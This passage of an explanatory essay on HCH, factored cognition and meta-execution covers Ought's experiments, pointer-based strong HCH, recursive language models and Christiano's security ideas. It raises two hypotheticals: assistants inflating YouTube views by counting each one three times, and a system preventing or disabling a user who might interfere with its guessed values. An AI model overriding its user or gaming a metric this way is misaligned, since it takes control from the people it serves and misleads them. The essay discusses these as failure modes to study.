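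Christiano was more optimistic about images. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters tell a judge what an image shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees mark the edge of the left ear, and so on, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel and the judge looks at it. He believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify images by working through the same claims in reverse. But the debaters know where the ears are because they can see the whole image. No copy in the low-bandwidth tree can, so the copies would have to search for the ears.

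Saunders pointed out that high-bandwidth overseers seem plausible because people would reason as they normally do, using their common sense. The appeal of the low-bandwidth version is that researchers have to work out explicitly how to reason before a model can learn it from them. Christiano's confidence applied mainly to the low-bandwidth version, so Saunders warned against finding the high-bandwidth version intuitive and then counting Christiano's opinion as further support for it. Hubinger was skeptical that low-bandwidth overseers could do very much.

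Saunders still thought the high-bandwidth version was worth studying, because if people can't divide a task when they have plenty of time and text, they won't be able to do it with ten words.

### Ten minutes of programming

Ought turned Shlegeris's proposal into an experiment called Relay, which ran from September to November 2018. The tasks were mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler that people solve by writing programs. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far, then handed both to somebody who hadn't seen the earlier work. Ought (2018) described Relay as a short exploratory project to see what strategies people came up with when they weren't required to use a tree of questions and answers.

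The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for problems like these. Yet a chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it. One incorrect line of code probably contributed to the failure. It remained until the last player because the program was too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

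One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these puzzles than people working alone, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. Ought didn't rigorously compare the two, and most chains were short. Fifteen of the 40 problems had five players or fewer. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. Relay also differed from HCH because the players were different people working in a line, with no tree below them to consult.

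### Judging an argument one step at a time

By October 2019, Ought had switched from dividing up the work of solving a task to dividing up the work of checking an expert's answer. One such experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), restricted how much text each person saw. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of this argument, at most about 600 characters, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

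The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the method accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it judged 69% of the claims correctly. With a single level, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, it judged 65% correctly. The two versions differed by only one true claim and one false claim, so the experiment gives no real evidence that the extra level helped.

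These are also the most favorable figures. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to choose how to combine their estimates and set a threshold for a step to pass. It made these choices after seeing the data, and another reasonable choice lowered accuracy for the two-level arguments from 69% to 59%.

The limit on text directly caused some of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Quotations calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support it. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to convey. In another review, a long paragraph left no doubt that the critic liked the film, though no single sentence said so. These are small, concrete examples of Dai's objection, since a reader of the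 whole text understands something that nobody can easily pass on in pieces.

Ought listed further reasons for caution. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and chose ones that suited two-level arguments. Some judges worked on several steps of the same argument, although Ought asked them about this and excluded the affected judgments. Ought hoped that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would improve the results.

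*Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a forum question, says that Ought's attempts failed and that this made many people pessimistic about factored cognition. It also notes that Ought concentrated on sub-problems that people could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require. Christiano's own definition of HCH gives each copy a few days. A relay with turns that long would be a fairer test of it, but would take much more time. Relay's 48 hours were enough for 288 turns of ten minutes, and the same number of turns at one working day each would take one person more than a year.

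## Weak and strong HCH: what the copies may say to each other

In weak HCH, the copies of H can exchange only short pieces of plain text, as in most of the examples so far. One copy writes a question, a new copy writes an answer, and the exchange ends. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers to data or to other copies, and a copy can ask follow-up questions of a copy it has already consulted.

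### Weak HCH and its bottleneck

Formally, weak HCH is a function J that satisfies J = R[J] and whose questions and answers are plain text that H can read in the time he has. Every call goes to a copy who has received no earlier messages. Beyond what H already knew, a copy knows only the question he received and the replies to his own questions, so the question he received has to include anything else he needs to know about the task.

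Ought's example of a task this rules out is sorting a list of a million items. If each item is one word, an adult would need almost seventy hours to read the list, and H may have only fifteen minutes. Sending half the list to each of two copies doesn't help, because the root would still have to receive all of it and write it out again. The sorted list would also be too long to send back.

The bottleneck is a problem only for long information that has no short description. For example, nobody has to send a copy the first million prime numbers, because the copy can work out the ones he needs or ask another copy to, but he can't work out the names of a company's million customers. Hubinger's strategy in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* depends on the copies repeatedly working out the contents of a program's memory instead of sending them to each other.

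Language models that call themselves with plain questions have the same limit. Yang and colleagues note that recursion doesn't shorten the input that a single call must read. If the answer is somewhere in a long document, something else has to find the right passage first. In one variant of their method, every call receives the original problem as well as its own question. This would help H see what a question is for, but he would have to spend part of his fifteen minutes reading the original problem.

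### Teams, and teams of teams

Alex Zhu nevertheless argues in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* that weak HCH is very powerful. A copy can write down his partial progress and ask another copy to continue, so the tree can imitate one person thinking for a long time. It can then imitate each member of a team in the same way, then a team of teams, and so on up to a corporation. Zhu concludes that weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy as large as that of the United States.

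He also thinks that many tasks divide better than people expect. To work on a hard mathematical problem, for example, H can think of possible approaches and then try each one, which leads to new problems that H can treat the same way. To think of an approach, H can look at particular features of the problem and ask whether he has solved anything similar.

The first step in the argument about teams works only if a person's progress fits into a note. To imitate a warehouse manager, a copy needs to know what she has learned on the job, but he can read at most 3,600 words about it in fifteen minutes. Real companies also depend on short messages, but their employees remember years of them and can look things up, whereas copies in a weak tree start with no memory of earlier messages and have no access to files.

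Zhu's rocket is a harder case, because H knows no calculus. If some copies managed to invent calculus, they would have to explain it in a reply short enough to read. Every later question that depended on it would have to repeat the explanation, which would leave less room for the rocket problem itself.

### Pointers to data

The first addition in Ought's taxonomy is a pointer, a label that stands for a message. H can ask "What is #1 × #2?", where #1 stands for 300 and #2 for 5019. The copy who receives this question sees only the labels. He can open one to read what it stands for, or pass it on unopened in his own question. Since messages can contain more labels, a short question can give access to any amount of data.

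This lets the copies sort the million items. The root receives the question "Sort #1", opens the label and reads "the list whose first half is #2 and whose second half is #3". He asks one copy to sort #2 and another to sort #3. They reply with labels for the sorted halves, and he asks a third copy to merge them.

The copy who merges the two halves looks only at the first item in each. If these are "Adams" and "Baker", he takes "Adams", asks another copy to merge everything that remains, and gets back a label, say #6. He then replies with "the list that starts with Adams and continues with #6". Twenty rounds of halving reduce a million items to single items, and the merging takes at most about nineteen million comparisons. No copy reads more than a few names, and the root doesn't have to read any.

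Pointers also reduce repeated work. A copy who decides how to approach "What is #1 × #2?" without opening either label would make the same decision for any two numbers, so the system can store his decision and reuse it for every multiplication.

### Pointers to copies and follow-up questions

In weak HCH, nobody can reach a copy again after he has replied. If a caller asks him for a height without saying whether to use feet or meters, he has to guess or reply that he needs to know. The caller can then ask again and specify the unit, but the new question goes to a new copy who has done none of the work.

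Ought solves this by separating creating a copy from sending him messages. When H creates a copy, he gets a label, @1, for someone who hasn't received any messages. H sends @1 the question "What is 300 × 5019?" and gets back the answer, 1,505,700, and a second label, @2, for the same copy after the exchange, who remembers the question and how he answered it. H can ask @2 to explain a step, which produces @3, and can still message @1 and @2 as often as he likes. He can also put @2 in a message to another copy, who can then question @2 himself.

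Keeping the earlier versions helps H check answers. H can ask @2 which step he is least sure of, then go back to @2 and ask whether the answer could be 1,506,700. The first question can't influence the second reply because the copy who gives that reply never received it, whereas a real witness would remember being asked.

Follow-up questions also let a copy learn. H could send one copy a calculus course, lesson by lesson, and keep the label for the version who has finished it. Anyone who received the label could then consult someone fluent in calculus without repeating the course. The copy would need additional time with each message. At fifteen minutes per message, a hundred-hour course takes 400 messages. Someone also has to write the lessons, so the method only spreads knowledge that some copy already has.

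One commenter on Christiano's posts worried that follow-up questions could make it unnecessary to divide problems. In iterated amplification, H consults a trained model that may already be more capable than he is. If he can keep returning to the same copy of the model, he could tell it to carry on until it solved the problem. The model would then train its successor by thinking for longer, which might work but would no longer depend on splitting up questions. H could be told not to do this, but the commenter suspected that allowing follow-up questions trades security for capability.

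The commenter has a point, because the number of follow-up questions determines how long one copy can think. A copy who has received 400 messages can know much more than one who has received a single question. But a long conversation also creates more opportunities for the kind of attack Christiano worries about.

### Why copies and messages never change

Nothing in this scheme changes after it has been created, a style programmers call functional. If H asks for #1 in sorted order, he gets a new label for the sorted list, and #1 still refers to the unsorted one. If he sends a message to @1, he gets @2, and @1 is unchanged.

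Ought's reason for the rule is that it keeps H's instructions simple: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a copy could change a message that others were using, he would also have to consider how the change would affect them. For example, if he corrects a wrong figure in a report while summarizing it, another copy who is counting the report's mistakes will miss one. Both copies acted reasonably, and their callers may not know that the two jobs were connected.

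Christiano gives a similar reason. Programs that change their data have conventions about which parts can change and when, and these differ from program to program. H would have to know the right conventions from the start. If the data never changes, he only has to work out a good reply to the message in front of him.

The rule is easy to follow for a simulated person, because a computer can save the simulation after every message, but it can't save a real person. In an experiment with human workers, Ought would therefore have the label stand for a workspace. Different workers could answer different messages to the same label, as long as the workspace contained enough information to put them in roughly the same state of mind. The copy who has finished the calculus course would be a set of notes that each new worker would have to understand in fifteen minutes.

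Talking to people outside the tree also causes a problem, because once H asks the user a question, he can't return to a version of the user who hasn't heard it. Ought suggests a label, &1, that nobody can duplicate. A copy who passes it on loses access to it, and sending the user a message uses it up. The user's reply then arrives with a new label, &2. This prevents two copies from holding separate conversations with the same user without knowing about each other.

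### Summarizing a book

The taxonomy includes the example of a book stored as a linked list, where each page is a message ending with a pointer to the next page. A 300-page book with 330 words per page has about 100,000 words and takes seven hours to read. The root gets the question "Summarize #1", where #1 is the first page, and has fifteen minutes to answer it.

He can't jump to the middle, because the only way to reach page 150 is through the 149 pages before it. So he first asks for a table of contents. A copy opens page 1, notes whether a chapter begins there, and asks another copy to do the same from page 2 onwards. After 300 copies, the root gets a message with twenty chapter titles and a label for each.

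He then asks twenty copies to summarize one chapter each. A chapter of fifteen pages has almost 5,000 words, which is still too much for one copy, so each asks further copies for fifty words on every page, reads the resulting 750 words and writes a hundred. The root reads 2,000 words in a little over eight minutes and has the rest of his time to write the summary. The whole job takes 621 copies.

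Pointers also help with details that the summaries leave out. The copy reading page 212 may not know who "he" is, but if he has a label for the previous page, he can look at it. The root might want to know why the captain left the ship in chapter 14. He asks the copy who summarized that chapter, who remembers that the captain received a letter on its ninth page and asks the copy who read that page what was in the letter. In weak HCH, new copies would have to read the pages again.

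This works because one of the summaries mentioned the letter. If the captain left because of a resentment that built up over 200 pages, each page may have contained too little to report, and nobody would know which label to open. Ought's experiment with film reviews ran into the same difficulty. Pointers let a copy reach any page, but somebody still has to decide which pages to read together.

### Which version people mean

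Writers use "strong HCH" for slightly different combinations of these additions. Ought credits follow-up messages to Christiano's post *Strong HCH* and pointers to data to another of his ideas, annotated functional programming. Christiano also separates strong HCH from annotated functional programming, describing meta-execution as a combination of the two plus "a level of indirection". Rohin Shah's similar 2019 definition of strong HCH adds dialogue with the copies a person consults, and messages that can contain pointers to other copies.

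In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, however, Hubinger introduces strong HCH by adding only pointers to text. The difference has little effect on what the tree can do, because a pointer to a copy can also serve as a pointer to data. For example, H can send one copy a page of a book and a pointer to another copy who has the next page. Anyone who wants that next page can then ask the second copy for it.

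Zhu's description of strong HCH in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* differs more, because it lets the copies communicate directly and "read and write to some shared external memory". Ought's scheme has no memory that a copy can change while others are using it. H can imitate such a memory by sending a label for a library with each question and getting back a label for a new version with the latest results. But if two copies work at the same time, he gets back two different libraries and must have someone combine them. In Zhu's version, both results are immediately available to all the copies.

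That is more convenient, but it brings back the problem of the corrected report. A copy who writes to the shared memory affects people he knows nothing about, and a persuasive mistake could spread to all of them. If messages can't be changed, the mistake reaches only copies who receive a version containing it. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views, though he would have put many small points differently, so Zhu's wording doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed.

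"HCH" alone can mean either version, depending on who is writing and when. Christiano's post of January 2016 defines the weak version, since Hugh's machine only answers questions, and refers readers to *Strong HCH*. Zhu wrote in 2018 that most people took "HCH" to mean the weak version, whereas Christiano by then meant the strong one. Shah wrote a year later that it almost always meant the strong version and that people rarely discussed the weak one.

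Weak and strong HCH both branch, and they differ only in what the copies can say to each other. Shah at first described weak HCH as linear, meaning that each person consults only one copy, as in the factorial example. A questioner pointed out that Christiano discussed a "branching factor" in the comments on the original post, and that Vaniver's Hugh asks about several lemmas separately. Shah replied that Christiano and Vaniver must have meant strong HCH. The questioner then asked how a linear process could decide whether someone should have laser eye surgery, and noted that Zhu describes weak HCH as a tree. Shah reread the posts and withdrew his claim.

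### Running any program

With pointers, the tree can carry out any computation a computer can. The usual argument uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that works on an endless tape of symbols. The machine reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, a rule determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next.

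Each copy of H does one step. His question contains the state, the symbol at the machine's current position, and two labels. One label stands for the list of symbols to the left on the tape and the other for the list to the right, both starting with the nearest symbol. He applies the rule, opens one label far enough to see the symbol the machine moves to, and sends the new situation to another copy.

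A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs only two rules. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or an empty cell, it writes 1 and stops. It starts at the right-hand end of the number, which here is 1011, or eleven:

| Copy | Current digit | Digits to the left, nearest first | Digits to the right, nearest first | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | none | Writes 0, moves left |
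| Second | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Writes 0, moves left |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | Writes 1, stops |

The tape now contains 1100, which is twelve in binary, and the third copy sends labels for it back up the chain. Each copy saw at most two digits, so the same method would work on a number with a million digits. In weak HCH, each copy would have to write out the whole tape for the next one.

Ought and Hubinger suggest lists with links in both directions, but two one-way lists are enough and work better when messages can't change. In a two-way list, replacing one cell means replacing the cells that point to it, then the cells that point to those, and so on along the tape. Ought also mentions another way to get the same result. Its system closely resembles the programming language Scheme, so H could probably follow a well-known short program that runs other Scheme programs.

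Hubinger's proofs compare the two versions using complexity classes. Weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* shows that strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program always answers correctly in finitely many steps. R is strictly larger than EXP because it also includes problems that take longer than exponential time to solve.

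The result for strong HCH also assumes that nobody can tamper with the pointers. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected to his assumption that H can do any polynomial-time computation, because multiplying a trillion numbers together takes only polynomial time and the commenter couldn't do it. The Turing machine construction requires much less of H, since each copy only has to look up a rule and write a short message.

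### Language models that call themselves

Researchers have since built language-model systems that use some of the same additions. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced the method that Wang later tested. It stores the long input as a variable in a Python session, outside the model's view. At first, the model gets only basic information about the input, such as its length and a short piece from the beginning. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up, and send pieces to other model calls. It can store their replies in variables without reading them in full, and it can assemble an answer longer than it could write at once.

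Zhang and colleagues tested this on several tasks with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. One task was to answer questions using 1,000 documents that together contained between 6 and 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Another required the model to classify and count nearly all the entries in a data set, and a third required it to compare nearly every pair of entries. The scores are out of 100:

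| Model | How it handled the input | 1,000 documents | Nearly every entry | Nearly every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Read it directly | 0 (too long) | 44 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | Variable, no calls | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | Variable, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | Variable, up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Read it directly | 0 (too long) | 36 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Variable, no calls | 46 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
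| Qwen3-Coder | Variable, one level of calls | 44.7 | 48 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Variable, up to three levels | 68.7 | 32 | 21.1 |

On the documents, GPT-5 got most of the benefit from the variable, which works like a pointer to data. The calls added only a few points, because code can search for names and keywords without anyone reading the whole text. The calls helped more when the model had to understand nearly every entry, because it could send each one to be read instead of relying on keywords to classify them.

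Extra levels helped GPT-5 on the pairs but lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on single entries from 48 to 32. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and that with more levels these errors also occurred in the calls. These tests were small, with 50 tasks for single entries and 20 for pairs, so GPT-5's rise from 56 to 58 on single entries amounts to one task.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) questions whether the calls are worth making. It compares them with a method in which the model instead revises its own code when it seems uncertain. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, this method could be both more accurate and faster, and the calls brought only marginal gains. That fits GPT-5's results on the documents better than its results on the pairs. How useful the calls are seems to depend on how much of the input a model has to read and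 understand.

It also depends on whether the model divides the problem well. Zhang and colleagues gave a later model, GPT-5.2, long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% when it could use code and calls, and 65.6% when it also received hints about how to divide the problems. In mathematics, its score fell from 26% to 5.6% when it had to divide the problems itself, and rose to 32% with the hints. The drop in mathematics should worry anyone who expects H to find good divisions for himself, though training may help. A much smaller model improved by a median of 28% across the main tasks after learning from 1,000 examples of a larger model using the method on unrelated tasks.

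In fifteen minutes, H can write perhaps a few dozen questions, so he needs several levels of copies to reach a million people. The model in these systems can instead write a loop of a few lines that sends a separate question about every entry, or even every pair of entries. A single level of calls can therefore cover a very large input, which may explain why these systems perform so well with so few levels.

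The calls aren't always copies of the same model, either. In the GPT-5 experiments, they went to the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini. With one level of calls, each call receives its piece of the input as ordinary text, so it can't pass the piece on without reading it. With more levels, the calls get their own programming sessions and can treat their input as a variable too. Variables can change within a session, but the sessions are separate, so a call can't alter its caller's data without the caller knowing.

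The method lacks dialogue. A call ends when it returns its answer, and the caller has no label it can use to ask a follow-up question. The models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also lack dialogue, and they are closer to weak HCH despite the similar name. Each call sees only the text of its own subproblem and returns only the answer. Commercial systems also divide work this way. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documents a beta feature in which a root agent gives limited tasks to several subagents that work in parallel, each with its own context.

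An earlier system did include a form of follow-up question. In *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a model working in a programming session can open another session for a subtask. If it calls the same subtask again, that session continues with its earlier history. This resembles sending another message to @2, except that the history only grows and the caller can't go back to @1.

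## Meta-execution and meta-HCH: people directing a computation

In strong HCH, the root still reads the question and decides how to tackle it. In Christiano's meta-execution, he instead works out how some agent should respond to the user's request. He receives the question "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?", where #1 and #2 are pointers, labels that he can pass on without opening. Pointer #2 refers to the user's request, so the question he receives has the same wording whether the request is to sort a list or to draft a treaty.

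Christiano wanted to use many copies of an agent A, who competently pursues some values, to build a more powerful and robust agent, Meta(A), with the same values. In HCH, A is the human, H.

### Christiano's formula

Christiano sums up meta-execution as "annotated functional programming + strong HCH + a level of indirection".

Annotated functional programming represents every object as a message made of ordinary words and labels, such as "the list with first element #3 and remaining elements #4". A copy can learn from the words what the labels stand for, so he can decide what to do with the list before seeing any of its elements. "Functional" means that no message ever changes. Strong HCH adds the copies and their follow-up questions.

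The level of indirection is harder to define. In *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?*, Donovan guessed that without indirection, the tree would start from the specific question the user wants answered instead of asking what an agent should do next. He also wondered whether indirection mainly makes the system more secure, while the other two parts mainly make it more capable. That seems mostly right, although indirection also allows more thought to go into each decision.

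### Selling a lamp

At any moment, a copy sees the text of a few messages and the labels in them. He can open a label, create a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by sending his own reply. Opening labels and sending messages use up his budget.

Suppose the agent keeps a shop's stock list. Its state, #1, is a list that gives the number of lamps as 4, and #2 is the message "We sold a lamp. How many are left?" The root could proceed like this:

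| Step | What the root writes | Reply from a new copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What kind of message is #2? | A report of a sale, with a request for the number left |
| 2 | Which product does #2 mention, and how many did the shop sell? | Product #5, quantity #6 |
| 3 | How many of #5 are there according to #1? | #7 |
| 4 | What is #7 minus #6? | #8 |
| 5 | Output the digits of #8. The new state is #1 with #8 as the number of #5. | None, because this is the root's own reply |

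The copies below him work the same way. The copy who gets the third question opens #1, finds that the first entry is about a product, #9, and asks another copy whether #9 and #5 are the same. The root learns that somebody sold something and wants to know how many are left. He never finds out that the product is a lamp or that the answer is 3.

His reply goes to an ordinary program, which can't act on a description like "the digits of #8". The program therefore sends narrower questions: first what string of characters the agent should output, then what the first character of that string is, and what remains without it. For each character, it requests the ASCII code, the number that stands for that character in a computer (51 for "3").

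A copy might reply to that question with another description, so Christiano breaks numbers down into yes/no questions, such as whether the number is zero and whether it is even. If the program halves the number, rounding down, after each pair of questions, it goes through 51, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0, and has the code after thirteen answers. If a copy replies with anything other than "yes" or "no", the program asks again.

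After that, the program requests the agent's new state. It doesn't have to break this reply down, because a state is a message. It stores the reply and uses it as #1 when the next input arrives. After a hundred sales, the stock list could be a hundred corrections nested inside each other, unless some copy writes a clean list.

This is far more work than an eight-word message needs, since the root could open #2 and read it. The method makes more sense when the input is too long for him to read or when somebody wrote it to mislead him.

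### A question that nobody reads

Ought takes the breaking up further in its example of a user who asks the system to read a book and explain why a character did something. The request begins with the word "Read", and the labels hide even that:

| Label | What a copy finds when he opens it |
|---|---|
| #1 | A question with first word #2 and other words #3 |
| #2 | A word with first letter #4 and other letters #5 |
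| #4 | R |
| #5 | A list of letters that starts with #6 and continues with #7 |
| #6 | e |

The copy who opens #4 sees a single letter. Christiano suggests that a copy could look at one word and then stand for that word in later messages, answering other copies' questions about it. Those other copies could then describe the sentence by its structure, for example as "the assertion that #10 has property #11". Together, the copies can work out what a sentence means even though none of them has read all of it.

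### From M(H) to M(M(H))

Ought describes the construction for any mechanism M(H) that makes calls to H. Each call shows H some context, such as a question and the replies so far, and H chooses an action, such as asking a sub-question. Nobody knows how H makes these choices, because his brain is a black box.

Meta-execution replaces H with a procedure X. Whenever the mechanism M would have called H, X replaces the context with a label that points to it and gives M(H) the task "What action should we take in context #1?" The complete system is M(X), which amounts to M(M(H)) because X itself uses M(H).

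In the multiplication of 351 by 5019, five copies of H made nine decisions: they sent four questions and five replies. In M(M(H)), a separate tree makes each of these nine decisions. If each tree needs twenty decisions by H, the whole computation takes 180 decisions. H still makes every decision at the lowest level, but his decisions are now about how to decide what to ask, and only indirectly about the multiplication.

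When M is HCH, the result is meta-HCH, in which a tree of copies works out each decision a node would otherwise have made. People use the name loosely, and Christiano and Ought both use the term "meta-execution" instead. Christiano's tree directs a single agent that receives inputs and acts, while in Ought's slightly different version every node of an outer tree is such an agent.

### More thought for each decision

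An ordinary HCH depends heavily on the person at the root. If he splits the question badly, good work by a billion copies won't fix the answer, and he may have only fifteen minutes to choose the split. In meta-HCH, he could have a whole tree of copies compare several ways to split the question and look for weaknesses in each.

The person at the root of the tree that does this also has fifteen minutes. But his question is always "What action should we take in context #1?", so H can work out a good way to begin before any user asks anything. Ought's system stores decisions, which lets it approach every multiplication in the same way. Here, stored decisions could supply the first step of every task.

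Ought contrasts this planning with what it calls reflection, in which H checks a computation after it has happened. The system gives him a label for the entire tree of questions and replies, and he can ask other copies about the tree. In Ought's example, H asks whether any part of the tree searched through more than a million possibilities, and learns that the largest search covered 220. Reflection could reveal a failure that no copy could see from his own workspace.

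Ought worries, however, that reasoning about a huge computation in small pieces may be as hard as any other large problem. If the copies could do it well, they could use it to repair their own methods, but they may need better methods before they can do it at all. Meta-HCH has the same weakness, because copies who are bad at splitting questions will probably also be bad at splitting the question of how to split one.

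### Keeping dangerous messages in pieces

Christiano proposed meta-execution in October 2016, mainly to improve security. Some inputs may cause a person to behave badly, through trickery, threats or something stranger, and a model that learns to imitate the person will probably have the same weaknesses. Meta-execution is meant to make such inputs harder to find, without anyone having to identify them.

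His simplest example is an H who fails whenever he reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one copy might see "not" and another "solitaire", while the copy who puts the sentence together sees only that somebody isn't doing some activity. The pieces have to be small. If H fails even when he thinks of the phrase, then "not playing so…" is dangerous, because he may guess the rest.

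The copies must also avoid writing the phrase to each other, although they don't know which phrase it is. Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random. If each of the three words has four equally good alternatives, a copy who wants to express the phrase's meaning will write the exact phrase one time in 125. An attacker then has to create a situation in which copies are likely to choose those words themselves, which is harder than sending them the phrase.

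In a large computation, some copy will still write the phrase eventually. If a thousand messages express the thought, the phrase will appear about eight times. Christiano hopes to deal with occasional failures by combining several attempts at the same task. He doesn't try to handle phrases that come up all the time, because an H who fails whenever he reads "one more" isn't secure enough to start with.

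A persuasive but wrong argument is harder to handle, because somebody has to judge it. Christiano imagines a copy who gets the question "Does conclusion #1 follow from premises #2 and #3?" and decides how to check this without reading the premises. He thinks people can often find such procedures, and that these procedures are more accurate than relying directly on intuition, but he regards this as something to test.

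Christiano also saw a possible obstacle. An argument might convince H, a description of how H evaluated it might convince him that he was right to accept it, and so on at every further level. No amount of meta-execution would then help. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure such an argument should be called misleading, since H would endorse every step by which it persuaded him. H's endorsement offers some reassurance, but an error in his standards would be present at every level.

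Christiano later added a note to his proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it had become clear meta-execution couldn't provide security on its own. The smallest pieces of a message also have to be simpler than the simplest attack on one person, a condition from his *Universality and security amplification*.

### Why the data doesn't change

Messages and copies never change in strong HCH either. Christiano's reason was that H would otherwise have to know each program's conventions for changing its data, which would be even harder in meta-execution. The tree might have to run any program, so H would need to start with a single set of conventions that suited them all.

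Many other designs could perform the same computations, but Christiano doesn't think this one could be changed much without becoming uglier. He invited readers to suggest an alternative that seemed as natural.

Ought considers allowing changes within a single workspace. Its example is the question of how many dimes would fill a bathtub. Slot A of the workspace contains the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimeters, and slot B contains a list of five ways to approach the question. A worker tries all five and has the results put in slot A, which erases the volume of the dime. A later worker who needs the volume has to ask for it again, but the change doesn't affect anybody outside the workspace.

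The shop's agent shows how a system can keep a memory without changing any data. Its old state is part of the question and its new state is part of the answer, and the old stock list remains available to any copy with a label for it. Ought proposes handling conversations with a user in a similar way. Each time the user writes something, the system starts a new task with a label for everything the user has said so far and runs the whole computation again, though it could reuse the parts that don't depend on the latest message.

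### Human transistors

Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* raises the possibility that people in such a tree would be like transistors, which switch on and off without understanding what the computer is working out. It lists as a major open problem whether people can safely split up every task they care about without in effect building "an aligned AGI built out of human transistors". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work.

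The problem is easiest to see in the Turing machine that adds 1 to a binary number. Each copy looks up a rule and applies it, so the result depends on the rules and hardly at all on who H is. If meta-execution works like this, somebody has to design the rules for a trustworthy mind, and whether H is wise or decent no longer matters much. The root who dealt with the lamp contributed something by choosing what to ask, but the copies who only confirmed that 51 isn't zero did not.

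Wei Dai questioned Christiano about this. Researchers could train H to notice ambiguous requests, but if H sees only small pieces, Dai found it hard to imagine training that didn't amount to telling H to carry out a hand-written algorithm. He asked why they would use a human at all in that case.

Christiano replied that even a person restricted to small inputs can express far more than anyone could write down as rules. He also accepted that people might write an algorithm that works but is far too slow to run, in which case iterated amplification could train a fast approximation of it. He put the chance of this at about 50%, assuming that iterated amplification works. This answers Dai's question about the human, but if researchers write the algorithm themselves, they can no longer base their trust in the system on its thinking as H does, and they need another argument that the algorithm is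 safe.

Christiano hoped to find a small core of reasoning that stays cooperative and becomes more competent as more copies apply it. He agreed that such a core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities at first, but expected it to improve with amplification. He didn't have such a core, but progress towards one was among the things he hoped to see before AI became very powerful.

### Splitting up the job of being helpful

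In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai extends his objection about translation to "corrigibility", which he takes to mean being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. He thinks people can apply much of their knowledge of corrigibility, like their knowledge of translation, only when they see a whole task. A person who divides up a request uses this knowledge to decide which parts to hand over and how to word them. Meta-execution splits even that decision among other copies, so perhaps no one sees enough of the request to apply the knowledge.

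Zhu's FAQ gives an example of how things can go wrong even when every assistant is trying to help. A user wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views, and another group, who don't know what the views are for, does this by counting every view three times.

Christiano gives a subtler case in the discussion under Dai's post. Suppose a copy asks what the user values and gets the label #1, then asks, "What behavior is best according to #1?" The copy who receives this question doesn't know that #1 is only somebody's best guess about a real person's values. If the user might object and interfere, the best behavior according to #1 could include preventing them from interfering. Christiano would instead ask, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is #1, what should I do?" A copy who reads this has a reason to check with the user,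 and should notice that something is wrong if the plan involves disabling them.

So the wording of a question can preserve some of what the labels hide, as long as H realizes that it matters. Christiano wanted H to be this careful throughout, even on mundane questions. For example, a copy that asks for the fastest way to make the user toast should also ask about the drawbacks of that method. He expected such care to require a larger tree for the same quality of answer. He thought it looked feasible but wasn't sure.

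### Finding the meaning of twenty words

Dai asked for an example of how a tree would break down a task, and chose a subtly ambiguous sentence saying that some of the undisciplined children in somebody's class "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's copy gets a label that stands for the sentence, stored as a list of words. He goes through every way of splitting the list in two and asks for the likely meanings of each half. He then asks what each pair of meanings would mean when combined, and how plausible the result is.

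The sentence has twenty words, so it can be cut in nineteen places. If the copies treat each part in the same way until they reach single words, they ask for the meaning of a phrase 3¹⁹ times, or about 1.2 billion. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, counting single words, so reusing answers greatly reduces the work.

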